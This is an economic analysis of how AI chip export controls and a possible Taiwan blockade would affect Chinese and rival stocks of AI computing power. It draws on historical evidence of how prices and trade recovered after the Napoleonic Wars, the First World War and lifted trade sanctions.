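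How soon chip deliveries resumed after a blockade would depend on the condition of the fabs. Once a new plant has its machines, testing the production lines and raising output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). A fab that its staff had shut down carefully should need less work than that, but its first wafers would still take several months to pass through production and packaging. A reasonable guess is that an undamaged fab would take six to twelve months to resume deliveries. Buyers could therefore lose about a year of deliveries in a five-month blockade.

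Destroyed fabs would take much longer to replace. TSMC says developing a new process, building the plant and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. A replacement that used an existing process could skip development, so three to five years seems more likely. The replacement would also need new EUV machines from ASML, whose other customers would be competing for them.

### How long an accelerator lasts

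Data-centre operators rarely publish failure rates. Meta is an exception. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it described 54 days of training on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and faults in the accelerators or their memory caused about 59% of the stoppages, or roughly 246. The annual rate is then

(246 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 10%.

That means about ten faults a year for every 100 chips. The permanent loss is probably smaller, because technicians can reset or repair some of the chips. But these chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

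Most owners replace accelerators because better ones are available. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the computing power of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption has doubled only about every 15 years. At those rates, a new chip does 4.3 times as much work as one three years older, and the old chip needs about 3.7 times as much electricity for the same task. A company that can buy the new chip therefore has good reason to scrap the old one while it still works.

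A buyer under an export ban does not have that choice, so a ban lengthens the working life of old chips. This explains why Chinese buyers have bid up the price of servers with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. A ban also creates work for repairers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one of them could handle up to 500 a month. Fans and power supplies are easy to replace. A damaged processor or memory stack may need parts from another broken unit, and those parts become harder to find over time.

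Losing Nvidia's software support would take longer to have an effect. Owners could keep running their chips on the software they already have, but they would gradually miss out on bug fixes and on new programs written for later chips. Nvidia dropped the V100 from its main programming toolkit in 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. Chinese engineers could write some of the missing software themselves.

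### Installed chips as a stock

These facts fit into a simple calculation. Let S be a country's stock of AI computing power at the start of a year, d the share it loses during the year, and N the new deliveries. Then

stock next year = S × (1 − d) + N.

Suppose China and a rival each start with one unit of computing power. Under an export ban, China adds no computing power and loses 10% of its stock a year, while the rival's stock grows 2.5-fold a year after losses. Both rates are illustrative. After three years, China has 0.9³, or 0.73 units, and the rival has 2.5³, or 15.6 units, about 21 times as much.

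Nearly all of that gap comes from the other side's growth. Even if China lost no chips, the ratio would still be almost 16 to 1. If the other side's stock grew only 1.8-fold a year, the ratio would be 8 to 1.

Now suppose a blockade stops deliveries to both sides. If each loses 10% of its installed chips a year, each has 0.73 units after three years, and the ratio is still 1 to 1. Even if China lost 20% a year because it had fewer spare parts, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.

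Chinese production changes both results. Epoch AI's estimates, which put smuggled chips at about a third of China's AI computing power, imply that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 40% of that total. Without foreign high-bandwidth memory, it might be closer to 10%. The table uses both rates and, for simplicity, keeps production constant for three years.

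| China's yearly output, as a share of its starting stock | China's stock after three years | Other side's stock for each unit of China's, export ban only | The same, with a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 15.6 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 1.81 | 8.6 | 0.40 |

Chinese production narrows the gap under an export ban, but the gap remains wide. Under a blockade, only China's stock grows, and at the higher rate it ends up 2.5 times the size of its rival's.

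China would start behind, however, with about 9% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly a tenth of what the rest of the world has. Multiplying the ratios in the table by ten accounts for this. A blockade would shrink America's lead considerably but not eliminate it. With 40% domestic output, China would be behind by 86 to 1 after three years of an export ban, but by only 4 to 1 after three years of blockade.

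The United States and its partners would still get some chips from outside Taiwan. In the example, normal deliveries in the first year are 1.6 times the starting stock. A tenth of those deliveries would add 16% of the starting stock a year, more than enough to replace losses of 10%. But this would require enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan, so a packaging plant in Arizona could help the United States more during a blockade than another wafer fab.

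China's stock of chips could also jump at the start of a war if Beijing let in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If there really are 600,000 of them, they would add nearly a third to the computing power the country had at the end of 2025.

### When conflict strengthens a chip ban

The ban would be most effective in a long confrontation that left Taiwan's ports open. Deliveries would grow each year, and only one side would receive them. A war elsewhere, such as in the South China Sea, could have a similar effect if ships and aircraft still reached Taiwan. Washington would then have little reason to sell China accelerators, and smugglers would have more trouble finding routes.

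A short blockade would mostly delay that effect. If the other side lost a full year of deliveries and its stock then grew 2.5-fold a year again, its stock would be 7.7 times China's after three years instead of 21 times, assuming both sides started with equal stocks and China produced no chips.

A blockade lasting years, or the destruction of the fabs, would make the ban on selling finished chips to China nearly irrelevant, because American data centre operators would want every accelerator that factories elsewhere could make and exporters would have almost none left to sell to China. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory would matter more, because Chinese factories would be one of the few growing sources of computing power. They would produce less without ASML's maintenance, so the Dutch government's decisions could matter more than whether Nvidia had a licence to sell to China.

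China might also gain control of the fabs. In a scenario in the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese state investors offer to buy 51% of TSMC during a blockade, with safe passage for Taiwan's ships and aircraft as part of the deal. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that fabs China seized in an invasion could not resume production, because the United States and its allies would withhold essential supplies. A purchase might leave the staff and machines in place, so production could continue for a while, but it would still depend on foreign parts and maintenance. If the allies kept providing these, Beijing could decide who got the world's best chips.

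The stock calculation also suggests that a successful ban could be dangerous, because the faster the United States pulls ahead, the more China could gain relative to it by stopping production for everyone. That alone would be a poor reason to start a blockade. China's military losses in the CSIS games were often higher than America's, and a blockade would cut China off from Taiwanese chips that it can still buy legally. But each tightening of the controls leaves China with fewer of those chips to lose, which weakens the assumption that Beijing would always want to protect Taiwan's fabs because China needs their chips.

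## How prices in separated markets came back together after past wars

When a ban or blockade ends, the price gap it caused gives traders a reason to ship goods again, and their shipments close the gap. Old price lists show that within a few years of the end of the Napoleonic Wars, some gaps were smaller than they had been before the fighting. They also show that gaps narrowed for a decade after the First World War without returning to their prewar size, and then widened again in the Great Depression.

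### How fast a gap closes, and where it stops

Hynes, Jacks and O'Rourke (2009), in *Commodity Market Disintegration in the Interwar Period*, estimate two things from weekly prices: how large a gap traders leave alone, and how fast they remove anything above that. Their model assumes that traders ignore a gap smaller than the trade cost, because shipping the good would lose money. Once the gap exceeds the trade cost, they ship, and each week the excess shrinks by a constant share. If M is the price gap and T the trade cost, then

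change in M over the next week = λ × (M − T) if M is above T, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is a negative number that measures the speed of adjustment.

Their worked example is Danish butter in 1913. It cost more in London than in Copenhagen in every week of that year. From the 52 weekly gaps they estimate a trade cost of 8.13 shillings per hundredweight, about 6% of the London price, and a λ of −0.2925. Traders therefore removed about 29% of any excess each week, and the time they took to remove half of it, its half-life, was

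ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.2925) ≈ 2 weeks.

Suppose a shortage in London pushed the gap up to 12.13 shillings, 4 shillings above the trade cost. The excess would fall to 2.83 shillings after one week, 2 shillings after two weeks and 1 shilling after four weeks. The gap would eventually settle at the trade cost of 8.13 shillings.

The estimate of speed is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.1395, so the usual 95% range puts the half-life anywhere between one week and about eight months. The trade cost is estimated more precisely, at between 5.86 and 8.58 shillings, because every week's price helps to estimate it, while only the weeks with a large gap help to estimate speed. Hynes and his colleagues therefore base most of their conclusions on trade costs.

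Estimates based on yearly prices show slower adjustment. Chilosi and Federico (2015), in *Early globalizations*, studied exports from Asia and the United States and found half-lives of 16 months for 1815–70 and 8 months for 1870–1913. They suspect that merchants dealt with most disturbances within the year, so yearly averages capture only the largest. Because the end of a war is a large disturbance, prices may take months rather than weeks to adjust afterwards.

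After a war, the cost of trade usually matters more to price recovery than how fast traders respond. In the invented example used earlier, a chip costs $24,000 more in country B than in country A during a ban, and ordinary trade costs are $1,500. If A lifted the ban and traders worked as fast as the butter merchants, the $22,500 excess over trade costs would fall below $1,500 in about eight weeks. If B then put a tariff of $8,500 on the chip to protect its own makers, the excess over the new trade costs would shrink just as quickly, but the price gap would settle at $10,000 until B changed its policy.

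### Cloves, cotton and wheat after 1815

In the 1760s and 1770s, cloves cost 15.7 times as much in Amsterdam as in South East Asia, according to figures O'Rourke reports. The Dutch East India Company had a monopoly on the trade and could keep the two prices apart. War ruined the company, which lost half its ships fighting Britain in 1780–84. The Dutch state took over its business after the French invaded in 1795, and in 1806 the government opened trade with Asia to other merchants. The price ratio fell to 6.5 in the 1800s, during a European war. It rose to 8.9 in the 1810s, then fell to 1.9 in the 1820s and 1.2 in the 1830s.

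Pepper followed a similar path. Its price ratio was between 4 and 5 in the mid-eighteenth century, 9.3 in the 1790s, 3.8 in the 1800s and 5.0 in the 1810s, then declined steadily in peacetime. For both spices, the wars temporarily widened the price gap but also removed the company that had kept it wide. The timing is rough because the figures are decade averages and the 1810s include both blockade and peace.

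Britain's East India Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, partly because wartime shortages and high prices had made the monopoly hard to defend. Chilosi and Federico find that prices in Europe fell relative to prices in the exporting countries by about 0.9% a year from 1815 to 1870, twice as fast as in the later age of steamships and telegraphs. Much of the fall came between 1815 and 1825. In 1816–17, the cost of shipping saltpetre to London fell by 75% relative to its price in Calcutta, too suddenly for better ship design to explain. The company had been renting large armed ships at high rates from a small group of London owners, many of whom were also its shareholders.

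Chilosi and Federico (2019), in *The effects of market integration during the first globalization*, attribute two thirds of the convergence between Indian and British prices over the century to the end of this monopoly. Peace probably explains part of that two thirds. The monopoly and the wars ended within about two years of each other, and the underlying statistical analysis has no separate term for the wars because it could not have separated the two effects. Peace at sea also let merchants use smaller ships with fewer guns. But the wars had disturbed Britain's trade with Asia much less than the Continent's, so peace alone should have narrowed the price gap by less than it actually narrowed.

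A monopoly could also come back. In the mid-1820s the Dutch government gave a new company the sole right to trade between the Netherlands and its colony in Indonesia, and it did not abolish this monopoly until 1868. The gap between Indonesian and European prices narrowed by about 0.5% a year between 1815 and 1870, compared with 1.2% for India. A second estimation method shows no narrowing for Indonesia.

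Chilosi and Federico estimated trade costs for cotton and wheat at four dates. The table gives these costs as a share of the price where farmers grew the crop. The first column is for 1816 for cotton and 1815 for wheat.

| Route | 1815–16 | 1830 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cotton to Europe | 58% | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Indian cotton to Europe | 231% | 23% | 18% | 0% |
| North American wheat to Britain | 94% | 91% | 21% | 1% |
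| Eastern European wheat to Britain | 152% | 85% | 33% | 4% |
| Eastern European wheat to Western Europe | 112% | 58% | 35% | 47% |

American cotton is the clearest example of recovery, because no trading company controlled it and Britain taxed it lightly. The cost of shipping a ton to Europe fell by about four fifths in the second half of the 1810s. By 1830 it was 23% of the American price, a little less than the 27.5% price gap between Charleston and Liverpool before the embargo of 1807. The two figures come from different methods, but they suggest that the market recovered within five to ten years of the peace.

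Much of the wartime cost of shipping came from the risk of losing the ship. *Foreign Wars, Domestic Markets* (Jacks 2010) notes that Britain lost 11,000 merchant ships to privateers during the wars, or 2 to 3% of its fleet each year. By 1816 marine insurance cost less than a third of what it had in 1810. It fell because the fighting had stopped, without anyone having to build or negotiate anything.

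British landowners gained from the gap in wheat prices because high wartime prices had raised farm rents, which they wanted to keep. Parliament passed the Corn Law of 1815, which in practice closed the British market to foreign grain for most of the seven years after 1816. A sliding scale of duties replaced the prohibition in 1828, and Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws until 1846. Cheaper shipping reduced the cost of bringing in Eastern European wheat from 152% of its price to 85%, but duties kept the cost from falling further. North American wheat was hardly easier to sell in Britain in 1830 than in 1815.

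Wider samples of European markets give a more favourable picture. Federico (2008), in *The first European grain invasion*, uses more than 450 price series for wheat, rye and candles to measure how much prices differed between markets. The spread was steady from the mid-eighteenth century until the French wars, when it widened abruptly. Federico, Schulze and Volckart (2021), in *European Goods Market Integration in the Very Long Run*, collected wheat prices from almost 600 markets and found that convergence sped up after the Napoleonic Wars, which they attribute to freer trade. Convergence stopped in the late 1840s and reversed after 1875. Many of those markets must have been in the same country, with no customs border between them, so the finding is compatible with a closed British market.

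### Part of the way back after 1918

The First World War greatly widened price gaps between markets. Rice cost 26% more in London than in Rangoon in 1913 and 422% more at the wartime peak. The gap for jute from Calcutta rose from 4% to 107%. These gaps later narrowed, and by 1927 the gap for rice was back to 26%.

The broader average recovered less well. The table compares trade costs, as a share of the price in the importing city, with their 1913 level, using estimates by Hynes and colleagues.

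| Year | Average trade cost (1913 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 1.60 |
| 1927 | 1.48 |
| 1929 | 1.42 |
| 1933 | 2.59 |
| 1938 | 2.68 |

Between 1922 and 1929, trade costs fell from 60% to 42% above their 1913 level. At that pace, recovery would have taken until the mid-1940s. The comparison is rough, because the routes with usable prices change from year to year. The 1922 figure is an average of nine routes, and trade costs were already below their 1913 level on three of them, all carrying grain from North America to Britain. Hynes and his colleagues suggest that the huge wartime grain trade had paid for better port and handling facilities. A war can therefore leave trade costs on some routes lower than they were before it.

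Trade costs rose again after 1929 and were still far above their 1913 level when the Second World War began. It is debatable how widespread the damage was. Chilosi and Federico find that price gaps for Asian and American exports of primary products widened only slightly between the wars, by a statistically insignificant amount, with no sudden break at the Depression. Duties on these goods averaged 27% of the export price in the 1930s, but most of the very high duties were on sugar.

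The two studies' findings differ partly because they cover different goods. Most of the exports that Chilosi and Federico studied were raw materials or tropical crops that European farmers did not grow. Hynes and his colleagues also included butter, maize and oats, which competed with European farm products. In their figures, the cost of getting cotton from New Orleans to Liverpool was 11% of the Liverpool price in both 1929 and 1933, while the equivalent cost for Danish butter in London rose from 10% to 24%.

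Falling prices also caused part of the 1930s rise in trade costs relative to prices. Between 1922–29 and 1930–38, the cost of moving a quarter of wheat from Buenos Aires to London fell from 7.90 to 6.54 shillings. But the London price fell from about 50 shillings to 28, so the trade cost rose from 16% of the price to 23%. A fixed per-unit tariff or fee becomes a larger share of the price as the good gets cheaper, without any new decision by a government.

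One of the study's most striking figures is doubtful. Trade costs for Argentine wheat in London appear to have more than tripled between 1929 and 1933, from 13% to 40% of the price, while those for Canadian wheat rose by only a third. Hynes and his colleagues link this to the preferences that Britain gave its empire in 1932. But in their own yearly averages, the price gap between Buenos Aires and London fell from 11.6% to 10.1% over the same period, and the estimated trade cost was back to 15% by 1934. The grades of wheat in the yearly averages do not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The wider pattern does not depend on this route. Trade costs to Britain rose by 62% for goods from British India and by 135% for goods from countries outside the empire, though the goods differed.

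### Why the second recovery failed

Shipping costs can explain the wartime price gaps but not those of the 1930s. Freight rates rose sharply after 1914 and stayed abnormally high until 1920. Findlay and O'Rourke use an older index, in which freight rates never returned to their pre-war level. Hynes and his colleagues prefer a later index, which has a better choice of routes and measures freight rates relative to the prices of the goods shipped. By that measure, shipping was nearly a quarter cheaper in 1930–34 than in 1910–14. From Winnipeg to London, freight never exceeded 10% of the wheat price, while total trade costs peaked at 30% in 1932.

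Tariffs are the most likely cause. The average duty on industrial goods rose from 16% before the war to about 26% in the 1920s in France, and from 10% to 19% in Germany. The war had encouraged farmers outside Europe to grow more, and when European harvests recovered there was too much grain. Factories had also opened in India, Australia and Latin America while European exports were unavailable, and their owners wanted protection. By 1931 duties on food averaged 83% in Germany and 53% in France.

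But the Napoleonic Wars had created the same kind of lobby. American mills had 8,000 cotton spindles in 1809 and 333,000 in 1817, and in 1816 their owners won a tariff that effectively shut out cheap Indian cloth. So wartime industries alone cannot explain why prices recovered better after 1815. Which goods appear in the surviving records can explain some of the difference. Europe grew no cloves or pepper and very little cotton, so few people there had a reason to keep them out. But it did grow wheat, and British landowners won protection from foreign wheat in the Corn Law of 1815. The Corn Laws were long gone by 1918, and the wheat trade between North America and Britain was among the first to recover after the war.

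Coffee is an exception to this pattern. It cost 16% more in New York than in Rio de Janeiro in 1929 and 104% more in 1933, although the United States had practically no coffee growers to protect. The exporting country's own policies probably explain much of the gap, since Brazil taxed its coffee exports and controlled foreign exchange in those years.

The effect of money and credit is harder to measure. A merchant has to finance a cargo for weeks and then convert foreign money into his own. Hynes and his colleagues accept that scarce trade credit and the collapse of the gold standard, which had fixed exchange rates, may have raised trade costs in the 1930s, but they cannot separate these effects from those of tariffs. Monetary problems also led to new trade barriers. France, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands stayed on gold for much of the decade, which left their currencies overvalued,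 so they limited imports with quotas. By 1937, quotas and similar limits covered 58% of French imports. It is unclear whether credit was easier to get after 1815, because the main study of price gaps in that period does not cover credit.

Governments tried to cooperate after 1918. Conferences in 1920, 1922 and 1927 called for freer trade, but the governments that attended kept raising tariffs. Many trade treaties required a country to give all its partners any tariff cut it gave to one, so each government preferred to wait for others to negotiate cuts and then benefit from them. The new states of Central and Eastern Europe added borders and tariffs. However, international politics had hardly been better after 1815, when most of Europe was protectionist and Britain eventually opened its grain market on its own.

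The largest difference may be how closely connected markets were when each war began. Before 1793, chartered companies controlled most of Europe's trade with Asia, and prices were so far apart that removing the companies could bring them closer than before even if tariffs stayed high. In 1913 markets were already closely connected, so a war could do much more to damage trade than to remove barriers to it. Trade costs low enough to be a great improvement on the prewar level in 1820 could therefore still be above the prewar level in 1929.

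The Depression also began only eleven years after the armistice, before the recovery was complete. Without the Depression, the slow progress of the 1920s might have continued, and the two aftermaths would then look more alike.

### Prices that nobody recorded

All of this evidence comes from goods that are much simpler than chips. Hynes and his colleagues used yearbooks containing 374 series of weekly prices from around the world, but kept only 27 pairs in which the same grade of the same good had a price in both cities. None of the evidence covers manufactured goods. Chilosi and Federico looked for prices of manufactured goods but gave up, because the surviving ones are scattered and refer to goods of different quality.

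The price gap may have closed much more slowly for the goods most like chips, such as machines, and historians would not know it. Textile machinery changed from year to year, as chips do, so a buyer who paid more for a loom in 1820 than another buyer paid in 1790 might have been paying for a better loom.

The records are also weighted towards Britain, with London or Liverpool as the importing city in 22 of the 27 pairs. Britain imposed no general tariff until 1932, while Germany and France had much higher duties on food by then, so the average probably understates how far prices moved apart elsewhere.

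The threshold model also assumes that the good is moving between the two cities, so it cannot be used to distinguish a revival of trade from a price gap that closed because buyers had switched to a domestic substitute.

### How chips would differ

Accelerators, like cloves and unlike wheat, are worth a great deal for their weight, and an aircraft can deliver them in a day or two. Buyers in Shenzhen and California can compare quotes within minutes. If a war ended with the factories intact and both governments let the trade resume, dealers would have a strong incentive to fly chips to wherever they cost most, and a price gap as wide as today's for B300 servers could start closing within days.

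The price gap for chips would probably take longer than two weeks to halve, because new supply would arrive slowly. A butter merchant could buy another hundred barrels in Copenhagen on any market day, but large buyers of accelerators order months ahead and wait their turn. A Chinese buyer who joined the queue at the ceasefire might not receive anything for several months. Until then, dealers could only resell chips that their owners were willing to sell. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would help at first, since they are already made and close to their buyers.

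If the war had damaged TSMC's factories, the price gap might close because American prices rose towards Chinese ones, until buyers in both countries eventually paid much the same very high price. By the usual measure the two markets would have recovered, although neither could get enough chips. After a blockade, analysts would therefore need to watch the level of prices as well as the gap.

A dominant seller can also keep prices different between markets. Nvidia could charge Chinese customers more for as long as it could stop others from reselling to them. It can make resold chips worth less by refusing to provide warranties and software support for them. The Dutch East India Company sustained a much larger markup on cloves, but it had no serious competitor. Nvidia would have to compete with Huawei, and the more of Nvidia's Chinese customers Huawei could serve, the less Nvidia could overcharge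 them. A war that weakened Nvidia's position could leave the price gap smaller than it was before the controls, as happened with spices.

Politically, chips are more like wheat, because China has a large industry that benefits from scarcity. Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington agreed to allow its sale. The history of cotton and wheat suggests that the price gap should close faster for chips that Chinese firms cannot yet match, above all those for training the largest models, than for chips that run finished models, where Huawei does best.

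The chip market before the controls was also closer to the markets of 1913 than to those of 1793. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same accelerators as American companies could, so ending the controls would not also remove an older barrier. In a full recovery, the price gap between the two markets would become very small again, which did not happen in the 1920s.

Rapid progress in chip design would make recovery hard to measure. If a ban lasted five years, few American firms would still be buying the chip that was scarce in China at the start, so the gap between its prices in the two countries would be a poor measure of how separate the markets were. Analysts could compare prices per unit of computing power instead, but that leaves out memory and software. The hourly rent for a named chip is probably the closest equivalent to the price of a fixed grade of wheat. Data-centre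 operators quote it often, and a weekly series from both countries would be enough to estimate a threshold model.

If both governments removed their restrictions and the factories were undamaged, most of the price gap would probably disappear within a year. If China kept limiting imports, the gap would last as long as the limits did. British landowners kept their country's import limits in place for 31 years.

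## How trade itself recovered after wars, sanctions and closed borders

A price gap can close without trade reviving, and the volume of trade matters more to a company that lost its customers. Economists have measured how fast trade volume recovered after wars, complete trade sanctions and German reunification. Their estimates of how long full recovery took range from about a year to several decades.

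### Trade between former enemies

Glick and Taylor (2005), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated how much trade wars destroyed between 1870 and 1997. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common currency. In simplified form,

ln(trade) = usual level for the pair + size of the two economies + effect of the year + γ₀ × (at war now) + γ₁ × (war ended one year ago) + … + γ₁₀ × (war ended ten years ago).

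Each bracket equals 1 if it is true of the two countries and 0 otherwise. The first term lets the model compare France and Germany at war with France and Germany at peace, rather than with another pair. The year term accounts for anything that raises or lowers trade everywhere, such as a depression.

The estimate of γ₀ is −1.78. Because the model predicts the logarithm of trade, the share of trade lost during a war is

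1 − e^γ = 1 − e^(−1.78) ≈ 83%.

A second formula gives the tariff that would reduce trade by the same amount:

tariff equivalent = e^(γ / (1 − σ)) − 1,

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods when prices change. If σ is 5, a common assumption, war has the same effect as a tariff of e^(1.78/4) − 1, or 56%. Glick and Taylor's own example gives 72%, but the coefficient in it does not match the results it refers to. The answer also depends heavily on σ. It would be 144% if σ were 3 and 29% if σ were 8. Buyers of a good with few substitutes keep buying even when its price rises steeply, so the 56% is a poor guide to AI chips.

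The table shows how much of the expected trade between former enemies was still missing after peace. The figures for the two world wars come from a version of the model that also accounts for neutral countries' trade.

| | All wars | Tariff equivalent, all wars | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | 83% | 56% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 year after | 72% | 38% | 90% | 76% |
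| 3 years after | 67% | 32% | 52% | 77% |
| 5 years after | 42% | 15% | 24% | 53% |
| 8 years after | 21% | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| 10 years after | 3% | 1% | None | 11% |

On average, trade hardly recovered in the first three years of peace. Glick and Taylor calculate that the loss over one year of war and the ten years after it is about 3.7 times the loss in the war year alone.

Former enemies resumed trade faster after 1918 than after 1945, although the cost of trading many goods stayed well above its 1913 level throughout the 1920s. Both findings can be true because the estimates of recovery control for losses that all countries shared in a given year. Trade between former enemies could therefore have recovered relative to trade between other pairs of countries, even while everyone traded less than before the war. After 1945, the Cold War put some former enemies, such as the United States and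 Hungary, on opposite sides of CoCom's embargo, which probably slowed the recovery.

The wartime estimate rests on only 75 pairs of enemies, because countries at war often stop publishing trade figures. More pairs, 338 in all, have usable data for either the war or the ten years after it. The date of full recovery is uncertain. In one version of the analysis, which counted many missing figures as zero trade and used a different statistical method, trade was still 27% low after ten years. In the other versions, the shortfall was 5% or less by then.

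Some earlier researchers found that wars reduced trade for only a year or two. Glick and Taylor explain why their results differ, using a 2003 study by John Oneal, Bruce Russett and Michael Berbaum as an example. That study counted armed disputes that fell short of war, which disrupt trade less, and left out the aftermath of both world wars as untypical. Its model also used the previous year's trade to predict the current year's. If a war has already reduced last year's trade, the model predicts low trade this year too, so its estimate of the war's effect includes less of the continuing loss.

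Both answers may be right for different conflicts. Glick and Taylor also found that shorter and less intense conflicts did most of their damage while they lasted. If the United States and China fought for a few weeks and then settled, the fighting itself might do little lasting harm to trade. A war of several years would probably be more like the world wars.

### Where the fighting took place

The gravity model already accounts for a country trading less when its economy shrinks, so the missing 42% comes on top of any trade lost through lower output. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, measures the fall in output using 170 conflicts that began and 158 that ended between 1946 and 2024. In countries where the fighting took place, output was about 7% lower after five years. Countries regained about half of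 this loss in the first five years of a lasting peace, but none of it if fighting resumed within five years.

In Glick and Taylor's model, 1% less output means roughly 1% less trade. If an economy five years into peace is still 3 or 4% smaller than it would have been without the war, its lower output therefore reduces its trade by only about 3 or 4%. Most of the missing trade between former enemies must have another cause.

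The main post-war estimates in the IMF study cover output, capital and jobs rather than trade, but its wartime results suggest one reason imports may recover slowly. Exports fall further than imports in major wars, with the ratio of exports to imports about 6% lower in the first year and 9% lower by the fifth. Foreign investors also withdraw and the central bank's reserves run down, so a country can come out of a war short of the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports.

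Balima and colleagues found that exporters recover better from war than other firms. They followed firms within 20 kilometres of the fighting for five years after it stopped. Productivity rose by about 25% at exporters and did not improve at other firms. Firms with strong finances also did better, while financially weak firms could not replace lost buildings and machines. The exporters may have been stronger companies before the war, so exporting itself may not have caused their recovery. TSMC exports most of what it makes and is financially strong, so it should be among the first Taiwanese companies to recover if its factories survive.

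### What wars cost neutral countries

Wars also reduce trade between countries at war and neutral countries. Glick and Taylor find that this trade fell by 12% on average, and that some of the loss lasted for up to seven years after peace. It fell by 42% in the First World War and 65% in the Second.

They then estimated what the lost trade cost, spreading it out as a permanent yearly loss of income.

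| | Neutral countries | Countries at war |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 6.8% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Second World War | 11.8% of GDP | 2.5% of GDP |

Neutral countries lost more because most were small and did most of their trade with the countries at war. In the First World War, trading more with each other offset losses equal to only 0.4% of their GDP. These loss estimates rely on an outside estimate of how much trade adds to income. With the more cautious values that Glick and Taylor also consider, the losses would be a quarter to a half as large.

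Balima and colleagues find much smaller effects on bystanders. Output in neighbouring countries and close trading partners fell by about 1% or less, and only for the first two years of a major conflict. But their data begin in 1946, so they include no war on the scale of a world war. A war between the United States and China would involve the world's two largest economies, so the older figures may be the better guide for countries such as Malaysia that trade heavily with both.

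### When complete sanctions end

*From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) covers complete trade sanctions that governments imposed and later lifted between 1950 and 2019. The sanctions affected 795 pairs of countries, counting exports in each direction separately. Trade fell by an average of 58% while they were in force, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of 19% to 78%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that trade continued at a lower level because some governments granted waivers or enforced the sanctions loosely.

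The older method, applied to the same data, gives a fall of only 38%. It assumes that every sanction has the same effect, and it can compare newly sanctioned countries with countries already under sanctions. Suppose a new sanction cuts trade between two countries from 100 to 60 in a year when trade between unsanctioned countries does not change. The true fall is 40%. But if trade between another pair, already under sanctions, drops from 60 to 50 that year, the older method may use that fall of one sixth as its baseline. It would then compare the first pair's 60 with 83 instead of 100, and give a fall of only 28%.

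Kwon and colleagues avoid such comparisons. They sort the 795 pairs into 37 groups by the years sanctions began and ended. For each group in each year, they estimate a separate effect by comparison with pairs that had not faced sanctions, and then average the effects. By their estimate, about two thirds of the difference in results comes from the weight that the older method gives to sanctions with small effects. The other third arises because that method mixes in what happened after governments lifted the sanctions.

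On average, trade returned to about its earlier level within roughly a year of sanctions being lifted. Over the ten years after lifting, trade was an estimated 7% above that level, but the 95% range runs from 30% below to 65% above. Trade rose above its earlier level after sanctions of six years or less, but only partly recovered after sanctions of seven to fourteen years. The difference between short and long sanctions is statistically significant, although the shortfall after long sanctions is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

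The next table shows how trade differed between sanctions with a given feature and otherwise similar cases without it. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Feature | While in force | After lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lasted more than six years | Unclear | 57% lower |
| Aim was to prevent or end a war, or concerned territory | 67% lower | Unclear |
| Sanctions failed to achieve their aim | Unclear | 28% lower (weak evidence) |
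| Both countries already belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Unclear | 46% higher |
| The countries already had a regional trade agreement | 31% higher | Unclear |

Trade did clearly worse with war-related sanctions only while they were in force. The estimate for the period after they ended is still negative, but too uncertain to show a lasting effect.

The rebound after short sanctions may partly be restocking. Buyers who had put off purchases or used up their stocks would order more than usual for a while. Kwon and colleagues note that their results do not show whether this extra trade made up for what the countries had lost.

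The evidence on long sanctions also comes from fewer cases than the number of country pairs suggests. Only ten of the 37 groups had sanctions lasting more than six years, and two of those ten account for about 80% of the yearly observations of long sanctions in force. The largest group appears to be the United Nations embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003. That embargo ended soon after the invasion of March 2003, and years of violence followed, so Iraq's trade might have recovered slowly even after a much shorter embargo.

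### From total bans to chip controls

The American chip controls began in October 2022 and will reach six years in October 2028. Kwon and colleagues used six years to divide their cases into two groups, but they did not look for a point at which recovery changes. There is no evidence in the research that recovery would suddenly become harder at six years. A control that lasts seven years probably does little more damage than one that lasts six.

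It is also unclear how far a finding about total bans applies to controls on one class of goods. A total ban cuts nearly every commercial link between two countries, even between buyers and sellers uninvolved in the dispute. Under the chip controls, American and Chinese companies still trade many other goods, and Chinese internet companies still order Nvidia's weaker chips. Sales staff, payment channels and technical contacts can survive, which should make recovery easier. But a narrow control also lets the target government concentrate its subsidies on a few products. Iraq could not have replaced most of its imports with its own products, whereas China is already making some of the chips it cannot buy.

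Kwon and colleagues found that partial trade sanctions had no significant effect on the total trade between two countries. Partial sanctions may still work, because if chips are a small part of trade, a control could stop every shipment and barely change the total. Likewise, total trade could recover within a year of the control being lifted while chip sales stayed near zero. Results by sector come closer to the chip case. Trade in manufactured goods with both civilian and military uses fell by 52% during complete sanctions, more than in the four other sectors studied. Agricultural trade showed little sign of recovery afterwards, perhaps because buyers had found other suppliers.

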